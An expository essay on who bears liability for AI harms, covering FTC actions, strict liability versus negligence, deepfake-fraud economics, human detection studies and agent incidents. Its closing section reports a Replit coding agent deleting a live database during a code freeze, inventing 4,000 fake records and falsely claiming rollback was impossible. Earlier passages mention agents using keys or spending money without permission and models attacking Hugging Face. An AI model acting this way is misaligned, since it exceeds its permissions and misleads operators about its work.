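The developer's position is different when the model has done what its user wanted. The dispute over Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant, illustrates this. One of Rytr's features wrote customer reviews from a few words of input and filled them with details the user had not supplied. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused Rytr of giving subscribers the means to deceive. It said some of them had produced tens of thousands of reviews. The resulting order barred Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews.

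Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that the law requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that a tool with many uses does not become unlawful because somebody might use it to lie. For example, someone who has bought a pair of shoes may want help writing a review of them. The dissenters also objected that the FTC had not alleged that any of the drafts had appeared online. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and that December the agency set the order aside, saying that the complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order burdened innovation.

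Ferguson was right that the case lacked evidence of harm, but it is less obvious that Rytr was a general-purpose tool. The FTC objected to one feature, which added details that were false unless they happened to match the user's experience. American copyright law has faced a similar problem. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders that people could use to copy films, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it allowed a claim against Grokster, whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses, because the company had promoted the software for piracy. These cases do not govern fraud, but they suggest it is reasonable to ask how the maker of a voice-cloning tool expected customers to use it, and what the company did once it learned that some of them were impersonating people.

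At an event on 25 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Ferguson criticised companies that describe AI agents as if they were people to escape liability. He said that if somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" By this reasoning, a business that uses an agent is responsible for what the agent does, which is also the idea behind California's AB 316.

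The remark is consistent with Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case, although some commentators saw a change of heart. In both, he put the responsibility on whoever directs the tool. That works when a company that can be located is directing the tool, but it doesn't help the victim of a deepfake like the one at Arup, where the criminal was directing it. It is also hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because nobody had told the models to do what they did.

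Five days after Ferguson spoke, news broke that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation had begun earlier in the year, before the speech. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The request for marketing material suggests a route that Ferguson's dissent leaves open. If a developer told customers that its models were safer than it knew them to be, the FTC can charge it with its own deception, without having to decide who is responsible for a tool's misuse.

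### Deployers' mistakes and suppliers' contracts

The case for holding the developer responsible is weakest when a deployer gives a sound model the wrong permissions. PocketOS left a powerful key in a file where its agent could find it, and Anthropic could not have prevented that by training the model differently. But the agent also used the key without asking, which was a fault in the model. Many incidents will combine deployer and developer faults in this way.

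A Colorado law passed in 2026, which takes effect in January 2027, covers automated systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a decision illegally discriminates against someone, the court divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. A developer would be responsible for training the system on skewed data, and a lender for using it for a purpose the developer had warned against. The rule does not cover a shop's chatbot that misleads a customer about refunds, but a legislature could easily write one that did. Juries already divide fault in accidents involving automated systems, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

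Dividing fault this way requires someone to find out what each party did. It can also leave the victim without full compensation, because if each defendant owes only its own share and the deployer is insolvent, nobody pays the deployer's part.

Contracts often decide who bears the loss before any court does. Suppose a dental practice rents a chatbot from a small software company that built it on a large developer's model. The developer's standard business terms typically cap its total liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year and disclaim any promise that the output is accurate. The software company's terms with the practice do the same. If the practice pays £50 a month and the chatbot's mistake costs it £20,000, it can recover at most £600 from the software company, even if a fault in the model caused the whole loss.

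An indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses, shifts the loss further in the same direction. Developers' terms often require a business customer to give one for claims arising from the customer's own application. If a patient sued the developer directly and won, the developer could then require the software company to cover the loss.

Developers defend these terms on reasonable grounds. A company that sells access to a model for a few pounds a month cannot know whether a customer will use it to write birthday cards or manage medicine orders, but the customer can. A low price with a liability cap may also suit most buyers better than a high price without one.

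Still, developers have accepted more risk when customers insisted on it. Starting in 2023, the largest ones promised to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringed copyright. Large companies had been reluctant to buy without that promise. There is no comparable promise for false output, perhaps because it is much more common and its cost is much harder to predict. A small deployer has little power to demand one.

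Some laws limit these terms. English courts can strike out unreasonable liability caps in a supplier's standard terms, and Colorado's new law makes contracts unenforceable if they would require one party to cover the other's own discrimination.

### Strict liability for developers

Weil made the best-known argument for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In negligence cases, courts mostly consider whether the defendant skipped a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, and seldom whether it should have gone ahead at all. Weil thinks this test is wrong for advanced AI because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. A developer could follow every accepted practice, release a dangerous model and owe nothing for the harm it caused. He would treat training and releasing advanced models as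 an abnormally dangerous activity, as American courts treat blasting with explosives. Developers would then have to weigh the whole risk of going ahead, including the part that care cannot remove.

He was also concerned about harms too large for any company to pay for. For these he proposed punitive damages, which are sums beyond what the victim lost, in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a £1 trillion disaster, which would bankrupt its developer. The expected harm is £1 billion, but the threat of a lawsuit after the disaster does little to deter the developer because it could never pay. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor incident first. If the court in the minor case adds £10 billion to the award, the developer faces an expected cost of 0.1 × £10 billion, or £1 billion, which equals the expected harm from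 the disaster.

The Hugging Face attack, which did limited damage and which OpenAI itself called a "warning shot", is roughly the kind of incident he had in mind. The proposal's weakness is that a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Experts' estimates of such chances differ by factors of a hundred or more, and the award would vary by as much.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while the industry is working out its norms. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better practice, as it has in computer security.

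Strict liability may also be a bad idea even if courts were willing to impose it. Much of the benefit of a model goes to its users, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm might hold back models that do more good than harm. Something like this happened with childhood vaccines in the United States. Lawsuits in the early 1980s drove several manufacturers out of the market, and in 1986 Congress moved most claims into a no-fault compensation scheme funded by a tax on each dose. Because the scheme still compensated injured children, it is as much a precedent for spreading the cost of harm from a useful product as for shielding its maker from liability.

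Deployers might also become careless if developers always paid. Courts can reduce this risk by cutting the award when the claimant was at fault, or by letting the developer recover a share from a deployer who ignored its warnings. The objection is much harder to answer for criminal misuse. A developer that had to pay for every fraud committed with its software would be insuring the public against fraudsters, and the makers of free software could not operate. I think this is a reason to limit strict liability to harm that nobody asked the model to cause.

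 The narrower rule would still cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

That attack is weaker evidence for strict liability than it first appears, because an ordinary negligence claim might well succeed. OpenAI has conceded that it left safeguards off and missed warnings. But a claimant can rely on those concessions only because OpenAI published them. Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and a less candid developer could have stayed silent. Under strict liability, victims would not need such concessions, but they would still need to know which company to sue.

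Members of Congress have proposed both approaches. According to Stanciuc, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would require developers to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack, and to pay for the harm if they did not. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. A victim in Hugging Face's position would have to argue under the senators' bill that OpenAI's limits were unreasonable, whereas OpenAI's announcement of 21 July would have settled most of the case under Trahan's draft.

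## Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

Economists of law would choose between the two proposals before Congress by predicting how each would change people's behaviour. They prefer the rule that minimises the total of accident losses and prevention costs. By this measure, some accidents are not worth preventing. A firm that spent £50,000 a year to avoid expected losses of £20,000 would waste £30,000.

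Fault is only a means of placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. To an economist, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the losses it would have prevented. Making that party pay gives others in its position a reason to take the precaution.

### Hand's test

The American judge Learned Hand put this idea into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a New York pier. The barges soon broke away, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. The bargee, who should have been on board, had left the evening before. She sank with her cargo of flour.

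Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if B is less than P times L. Hand gave no figures. He reasoned that the wartime harbour was crowded and hurried, which made accidents likely, and that it was fair to expect the owner to keep someone aboard during working hours.

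The careless owner was also a victim, because it owned the barge that sank. The court therefore let it recover only two thirds of the loss from the sinking, one third from each of the two companies responsible for the loose lines. It recovered in full for the hole, which the bargee could not have prevented.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, took a broader view in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted accident law to reduce three kinds of cost: the cost of accidents and of avoiding them, the extra hardship when a loss falls on a few people instead of many, and the cost of running the legal system (summarised in Coleman, *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, 2005).

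To reduce the number and severity of accidents, Calabresi proposed making the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, bear the loss. Suppose a thousand customers ask a shop's chatbot about refunds. If each spends two minutes checking the answer against the shop's written policy, the checking takes about 33 hours in total. If an employee can correct the chatbot in an hour, the shop is the cheapest cost avoider.

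Hand's test requires a court to decide whether a precaution was worth taking, while Calabresi's approach requires it only to choose which party bears the loss, since that party then has an incentive to work out which precautions are worthwhile. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) therefore asked which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison.

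Calabresi thought that ordinary negligence law did this job very badly. Richard Posner, another judge and a founder of the economic approach, objected that Calabresi had never studied how negligence law worked in practice. In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, Posner (2005) cited later research, much of it on car accidents, suggesting that liability for fault does reduce accidents, though he admitted that the body of research was still small.

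### A worked example: a deepfake call

The following figures are invented. A firm faces a 2 per cent chance each year of losing £1,000,000 to a deepfake call, so its expected loss is £20,000 a year. Three precautions are available:

- Under a call-back rule, staff must ring the person who requested a payment, on a number already on file, before they send money.
- Under a consent check, the voice-cloning company requires proof that the owner of a voice has agreed to the copy.
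- The firm can train its staff to recognise deepfakes.

| Precaution | Who can take it | Yearly cost | Cut in risk | Expected loss prevented if used alone | Expected loss prevented if the firm already calls back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call-back rule | The firm | £3,000 | 75% | £15,000 | – |
| Consent check | The voice-cloning company | £1,000 | 30% | £6,000 | £1,500 |
| Staff training | The firm | £4,000 | 10% | £2,000 | £500 |

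The last column assumes that each precaution removes a fixed percentage of whatever risk remains. The call-back rule cuts the expected loss from £20,000 to £5,000, and the consent check then removes 30 per cent of that, or £1,500. The check costs £1,000, so it is still worth adding. Training costs more than it saves even when it is the only precaution.

The right way to apply Hand's formula is to compare the cost of a precaution with the reduction in expected loss it brings. A careless reading would require training because it costs less than the original expected loss of £20,000.

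With no precautions, the total cost is £20,000 a year. With the call-back rule alone, it is £8,000, made up of £3,000 for the rule and £5,000 in expected losses. Adding the consent check lowers it to £7,500. Adding training as well would raise it to £11,150.

The cheapest cost avoider is hard to identify in this example. The consent check prevents £6 of losses for every pound spent and the call-back rule prevents £5, which suggests the voice-cloning company. But if only one party could act, it should be the firm, because the call-back rule prevents far more in total. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, explains the difficulty. The concept of a cheapest cost avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone, in which case only one of them should act. Here neither can, and both should act.

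### How the liability rule changes what each party does

Now suppose that the firm and the voice-cloning company each do whatever costs them least, and that they have no contract with each other. (The table leaves out the criminal, whom victims can seldom sue.)

| Rule | What the firm does | What the voice-cloning company does | Total yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm bears every loss | Calls back | Nothing | £8,000 |
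| The company pays for every loss | Nothing | Checks consent | £15,000 |
| Each pays half, whatever it did | Calls back | Nothing | £8,000 |
| The company pays only if it skipped the check | Calls back | Checks consent | £7,500 |
| The company pays unless the firm skipped the call-back | Calls back | Checks consent | £7,500 |

Putting the whole loss on one party removes the other's reason to take precautions. This does much more damage when the company pays for all of it, because a firm that expects full compensation won't spend £3,000 on the more effective precaution.

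An equal split doesn't help in this case. Once the firm calls back, the consent check prevents £1,500 of losses, but the company would save only half of that, so it would be spending £1,000 to save £750.

The fourth rule is ordinary negligence, and the fifth is strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. Both work because each party can escape the loss, or avoid adding to it, only by taking its own precaution. Shavell shows that they lead both parties to take the right amount of care if courts set the required standards correctly. Comparative fault does too, and unlike the equal split, it makes a careless party pay the whole loss if the other party was careful.

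The choice between these rules therefore depends partly on what it costs to run them. Shavell cites estimates, the latest from 2000, that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Under the fifth rule, the company would expect to pay the firm £3,500 a year. At that rate, processing the claims would cost another £3,500, seven times the £500 that the consent check saves. Under the fourth rule, a company that checks consent owes nothing, so there should be fewer claims, but each one costs more because the parties will argue about whether the company was careful.

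The consent check could easily be worth more than the example suggests, because it protects every potential victim at once. If the same £1,000 protected ten such firms, it would prevent £15,000 of losses a year even after all ten had adopted call-backs.

Lawsuits also work badly for small losses. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how OpenAI's experimental AI agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission in February 2025. Nobody would sue over that amount. But if an agent did this to a million people, the total would be more than $31 million, and the threat of individual claims would give its developer almost no reason to prevent it. No-fault compensation schemes, one remedy Haykel discusses, would pay victims faster, but they deter carelessness only if someone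 also charges the companies whose products cause the losses.

### How often the risky activity takes place

The number of accidents depends on how often people do something risky as well as how carefully they do it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates this with drivers and pedestrians. Under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents he still causes, so he will drive even when a trip is worth less to him than the risk it creates for pedestrians. Under strict liability he pays for every accident he causes, so he drives only when the trip is worth that risk.

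The same applies to chatbots. Suppose a shop gains 5p from each conversation its chatbot handles, but wrong answers cost customers an average of 8p per conversation, even after the best available testing. Under negligence, the shop will run the chatbot because it has been careful and owes them nothing, although each conversation leaves the shop and its customers together 3p worse off on average. Under strict liability, it will switch the chatbot off.

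Customers could solve this themselves by avoiding shops with bad chatbots, but only if they knew which shops those were. Shavell's example is food poisoning in restaurants. If diners knew each restaurant's record, a dirty restaurant would lose business even if it were never liable. If they know only the average for all restaurants, a clean one cannot charge more for being clean, and without liability all of them will take too few precautions. Customers of chatbots mostly know no more than the average error rate, and few know even that.

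Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court cannot observe. A judge can find out whether an AI company had a monitoring system, but will struggle to establish how attentively its staff read the alerts. The company therefore gains little under negligence from having staff read them attentively, whereas under strict liability it avoids paying for any loss that this prevents.

The weakness of strict liability is that it gives victims no reason to take risks less often. A firm that is sure of compensation as long as it calls back to confirm the request has no reason to stop arranging large payments by video call, even though calling back doesn't remove all the risk. Shavell proved that no rule based on the two sides' care can get both their care and their activity right, so the better rule depends on whose activity matters more. For shop chatbots it is surely the shop's, because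 customers don't ask about refunds excessively often. For deepfake fraud it is less clear whose activity matters more.

### When nobody knows the costs

All these calculations need figures that nobody has for new AI systems, though errors in the figures matter less for some precautions than for others. In the deepfake example, the call-back rule is worth its cost as long as the yearly chance of a fraud is above 0.4 per cent, so the firm's estimate of 2 per cent could be five times too high and the firm would still be right to adopt the rule. Once the firm calls back, the consent check is worth its cost only if the yearly chance is above about 1.3 per cent, so it would waste money if the true figure were 1 per cent.

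Courts can therefore apply Hand's test with some confidence to precautions that are cheap and very effective, such as giving an agent a key that can't delete the database. The test is much less useful for precautions whose value depends on the exact probability of an event that has happened once or never.

The economist Mario Rizzo went further. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of his 1980 article, explains his argument that technology changes too fast for courts ever to find the efficient answer, so they should prefer strict liability, which doesn't require them to find it. Strict liability does need less information, since a court only has to measure the harm. But most of this advantage disappears when the victim's care also matters, because the court must then decide how careful the victim should have been.

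*Optimal Deterrence and Accidents*, published by Calabresi in 1975, offers a more useful response to uncertainty. It argues that the law should require a precaution that is certainly worthwhile, but put the loss on the group best placed to find out when nobody is sure. By this reasoning, a regulator could require businesses to call back before large transfers, while losses from unfamiliar agent behaviour would fall on whoever sees the most failures, usually a developer or a platform. Railway, for example, had already heard from another customer who lost a database to the same command that later erased PocketOS's, but PocketOS knew nothing about it.

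In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) applied the economic approach to developers, deployers and victims together. He argued that deployers often cannot judge an agent's risks unless the developer describes them, so courts should expect more care from better-informed deployers. This would give developers a reason to disclose their products' faults, because a better-informed deployer would bear more of the blame. Someone who doesn't know that AI is involved, such as a patient whose scan an AI system reads, can't take precautions against it, so making that person bear the loss would not improve anyone's behaviour.

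Parties may also not know one another's costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, considered accidents that either of two parties could have prevented alone. If neither knows which of them a court will later call the cheapest cost avoider, each has a reason to leave precautions to the other, since a precaution by one protects both from liability. The parties therefore take too little care. A firm and its bank could easily be in this position over a suspicious payment. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa recommend fines for anyone who breaks a safety rule, whether or not an accident follows. Their model assumes an ideal regulator, though, and real regulators have information problems too.

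### Defendants who cannot pay and insurers who will not

The threat of liability also weakens when a company has little to lose. Suppose the voice-cloning company in the example has assets of £100,000, so it can't lose more than that whatever a court orders. If it must pay unless the firm skipped the call-back, the consent check reduces its yearly chance of having to pay from 0.5 to 0.35 per cent. That is worth £150 a year to the company, so it won't spend £1,000 on the check. Under negligence, skipping the check would cost it an expected £500 a year, which is still less than the price of the check. Larger damages wouldn't change this, because the company already couldn't pay the existing ones.

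Insurance usually compensates victims, and it need not make companies careless. Shavell shows that if insurers can observe how careful customers are, they will charge careful ones less, which gives customers an incentive to take care, as the threat of a lawsuit would. If insurers cannot observe this, they will make customers bear part of each loss. Insurers already do something similar with payment fraud. Many policies that cover losses when employees are tricked into sending money cap that cover well below the policy's main limit, and some pay only if staff verified the request by calling back.

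Some insurers have begun to withdraw from covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. These remove cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, though one version removes it only for harms such as defamation.

W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It excludes claims arising from anyone's use of AI, not only the policyholder's. Its examples include a chatbot's promises and a failure to detect a third party's AI-generated content. Under that wording, an airline in Air Canada's position would probably have no cover, and neither would directors whose shareholders sued them over a deepfake fraud. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that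 AIG and Great American had also asked US regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

We cannot tell from an exclusion in a form how many policies contain it, and other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors, as the German reinsurer Munich Re has done since 2018. Still, insurers' retreat is a problem for the economic view. Shavell argues that the choice of rule need not depend on who can best bear risk, but he assumes that everyone can buy insurance at a fair price.

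It also assumes that accidents happen independently, so that an insurer with many customers can predict its total claims for the year. This is roughly true of car crashes, but a single update that made thousands of dental chatbots misread dates would produce all the claims at once.

### Whether desert matters apart from incentives

Many people believe that a wrongdoer should pay because of what it did, whatever effect this has on anyone else. In the economic view, a penalty should rise as the chance of being caught falls, since otherwise a company that is caught once in ten times can still profit from wrongdoing. *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Kahneman, 2000) found that the punitive damages people chose hardly changed when that chance was varied. This doesn't prove the economic view wrong, but it suggests that jurors who are told to apply it may not do so.

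Coleman, a philosopher of law, made a more fundamental objection. Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents in general, but a person who has been harmed asks whether a particular party wronged them and now owes them repair. Coleman thinks tort law exists to answer the second question, and that treating accidents only as costs leaves out duty and responsibility. His criticism carries some extra weight because he had earlier helped to build the approach he was attacking, and he describes that work as a mistake.

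The legal scholar George Fletcher also based liability on fairness, but he did so by comparing the risks that the two parties impose on each other (*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, 1972). A voice-cloning company exposes the firm to fraud, while the firm exposes the company to no similar risk. On this approach, the firm has a good claim unless the company has an excuse, even if the firm could have prevented the loss more cheaply.

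Defenders of the economic view can accept part of this. Posner suggested that moral and economic tests of carelessness may often give the same answer. They probably do in the deepfake example, since most people would blame a company that refused to spend £1,000 to prevent £1,500 of other people's losses. The two views differ over accidents that were not worth preventing. Under negligence the victim bears those losses, though as Coleman points out, nobody claims that the victim is responsible for them. Calabresi proposed spreading such losses through insurance or a public fund, which helps only where one of these exists.

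Blame and the cheapest-cost-avoider test can also give different answers when a victim did nothing wrong but could have prevented the loss. Suppose a pensioner sends £5,000 to a criminal who has cloned her daughter's voice. She could have hung up and rung her daughter, which takes a minute, so she looks like the cheapest cost avoider. Many people would find it cruel to leave her with the loss for that reason. An economist who counted the full burden of the precaution might agree, because she would also have to hang up on her daughter's genuine calls unless she could tell the difference by listening.

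## Could a careful person have noticed the deception?

Unless she rang back, the pensioner had to judge by ear whether the caller was really her daughter, and experiments suggest that most people do this badly. Calling a victim careless implies that care would have prevented the loss, so carelessness does not explain the loss if a careful person would probably have believed the caller too.

### Cloned voices

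Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested listeners in conditions close to those of a fraudulent phone call. They used a commercial service, ElevenLabs, to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings each. Then 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some clips were synthetic. When they heard a real voice and its clone, they thought it was the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely mistook two different people with similar voices for one, so they weren't simply answering "same" to every pair.

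Another 300 listeners knew that some clips were AI-generated and tried to pick them out. They recognised 60.8 per cent of the clones and accepted 67.4 per cent of the real voices as real, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, got a lower figure with clones from the same service. Their 172 participants, all aged 18 to 30, heard each clip once and were right 54 per cent of the time. Participants' confidence in an answer gave almost no indication of whether it was correct.

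People have also become more suspicious of real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, analysed an online game in which 1,768 players judged clips that included fakes from 138 voice systems. Players recognised 71.2 per cent of the fakes, about the same as in a similar game in 2021, but accepted only 64.1 per cent of the real recordings, down from 72.7 per cent. Listeners probably grew warier as the fakes improved, which would explain why they recognised about the same share of fakes. Players recognised only 61.3 per cent of the fakes from commercial services, which criminals can easily buy. Practice helped a little, but accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds.

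Scam calls may be harder still. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had people and synthetic voices read the same scam call openings, including every "um" and "uh". Listeners correctly identified voices as human or synthetic 37.5 per cent of the time, but with only 22 listeners, the result does not show that people do worse than guessing.

All these listeners were judging strangers' voices, whereas the pensioner knows her daughter's. According to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, clones may be less convincing to people who know the speaker well, but its experiments used only unfamiliar voices.

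Telling people to pay attention probably won't make much difference to whether they notice a voice deepfake. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), listeners scored 68 per cent when they had nothing else to do and 66 per cent when they had a second task.

### Deepfake video

Most experiments with video have produced better scores, though the older ones did not. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers covering 86,155 people and found an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent across all kinds of media and 57.3 per cent for video. The margin of error on the overall figure ran from 48.9 to 62.1 per cent, so people may have been guessing. For still pictures of faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found an average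 of 56.1 per cent.

In newer video experiments, people were right about 60 to 80 per cent of the time. These experiments used different fakes from the older ones, so they do not show that people have improved. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 200 people on videos in which software had swapped one face for another. Participants were right 74.3 per cent of the time on clips taken from YouTube and 78.4 per cent on home videos filmed with phones. But in 17 to 19 per cent of their judgements they were confidently wrong, and they mostly erred by mistaking fakes for real videos.

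Feedback helped only modestly. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people 40 videos, told them after each one whether it was real, and then showed them the same videos in a different order. Accuracy rose only from 63.3 to 68.0 per cent, although participants had already been told every answer. With a second set of videos, it rose from 59.5 to 68.2 per cent. Participants overrated their own accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

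An employee on a call has to judge whether the speaker is the person they appear to be. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people made the same judgement and correctly identified 73.3 per cent of the fakes. The sample is very small, but the figure is close to the others.

These scores probably overstate what people would notice at work. Participants knew some of the clips were fake, and Ivory and colleagues warn that detection may be much worse when people have no reason to be suspicious. But participants could not talk to the person on the screen. The police said the footage in the Arup call was pre-recorded, so an unexpected question might have exposed it. Such questions are less useful against software that alters a caller's face and voice live.

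People's ability to spot deepfakes is a poor basis for a rule, even when they are fairly good at it. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people recognised 72 per cent of deepfake videos and 79 per cent of real ones. Suppose an employee with this accuracy takes 1,000 video calls, one of which is fake. She has a 28 per cent chance of believing the fake one, and she will wrongly suspect about 210 of the others. No office could work with that many false alarms, so in practice she would learn to ignore her doubts, which would make her more likely to miss the fake.

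### Calling back

A call-back does not depend on the quality of the fake. If the employee rings the chief financial officer on a number already on file, even a perfect deepfake fails, since the real officer answers. To get round it, the criminal must take over the phone line or persuade the employee not to ring. None of the detection experiments involved calling anyone back, so they do not measure how much fraud the practice prevents.

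Checking a request by phone takes much less skill than spotting a fake, and most people can do it. *Deepfake Social Engineering*, an article by the security company Threatcop, describes an experiment in which 454 people judged 20 videos. Some of them first received a list of visual clues to look for, and they did no better than the rest. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, found mixed results from attempts to improve people's ability to detect deepfakes.

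Embarrassment often stops employees from checking whether a caller is genuine. Proton, which sells encrypted email, points out that questioning a senior colleague's face on a video call can feel like an accusation. It advises making the check routine, so that nobody has to voice a suspicion. An employer can do this by requiring the check for every large payment, including those that look genuine. An employee who adopts such a rule alone has to explain to the chief financial officer why the payment must wait.

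The Arup employee found out about the fraud by checking with head office. The same check before the first transfer would probably have prevented it. Whether it was careless not to check depends mostly on whether Arup required the check, which the company has not said.

### Training staff to notice

Many organisations train staff to recognise deception. The best evidence on such training concerns phishing, fraudulent messages that try to make the reader click a link or give away a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. The hospital system randomly divided staff into five groups and sent each employee a simulated phishing email about once a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link immediately saw training material,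 in a different format for each group. In the fifth, they saw an error page.

Trained staff clicked on phishing emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. Which email they received mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent fell for one about holiday policy. Trained and untrained staff fell for the holiday message at about the same rate. It also made no difference how recently someone had taken the annual security course.

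One likely reason is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They followed more than 1,300 staff at 20 companies in one European group through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The success rate of the simulated attacks halved within six months. Compulsory training may well work better than a page that people can close. However, the study had no untrained group for comparison, and the share of recipients who fell for each email ranged from none to 36 per cent, so a run of emails that were easier to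 spot could have produced the same fall.

The design of the training may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page also seemed to make another click slightly more likely. Pages that appealed to emotion or explained how to report a message largely removed this effect. Pages that marked the suspicious features of the email slightly increased it, which is further evidence against teaching people to look for clues.

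In the San Diego study, about one employee in ten clicked on a typical email, so under Reason's substitution test the person who clicked looks less careful than most colleagues. But 56 per cent of staff clicked at least once in eight months, so an employer can be almost certain that somebody will click, and that it will often be somebody who avoided the last few emails. The employer can fairly ask that person to report the click quickly, but it is unreasonable for the employer to have no defence after a click.

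Staff usually have time to check a large payment, whereas clicking a link takes a second, so these results do not show that training in payment procedures is useless. Staff who learn a call-back rule only have to remember it.

### The Replit incident

A further difficulty for operators is that an AI agent is often their main source of information about what it has done. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted his live database, which covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Secure Agentics, a newsletter about AI security.

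The agent also filled a table with 4,000 fictitious people. Secure Agentics writes that it did this "to cover its tracks", and OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written summary, gives the same reason, but neither offers evidence of a motive. The agent's own explanation, that it had "panicked", deserves as little weight as the later confession by PocketOS's agent.

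Lemkin then asked whether he could get the data back. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told him a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work in this case. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already stated that a rollback covered changes to the database.

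Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that he promised Lemkin a refund. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which users can plan changes with the agent without letting it make them.

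Lemkin could have guarded against some of these failures more easily than others. He had told the agent not to change anything, but the instruction did not block it from making changes. He could have kept his live data away from an experimental tool, but Replit was better placed to build that separation for all its customers, and it later did. The false statement about recovery was easy to test, and he tested it. The invented records were harder to detect because a made-up executive looks much like a real one in a table, so he would have needed a source outside the agent to check them against. A lawyer with a suspect citation has such a source in any legal database.

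### How often agents give false reports

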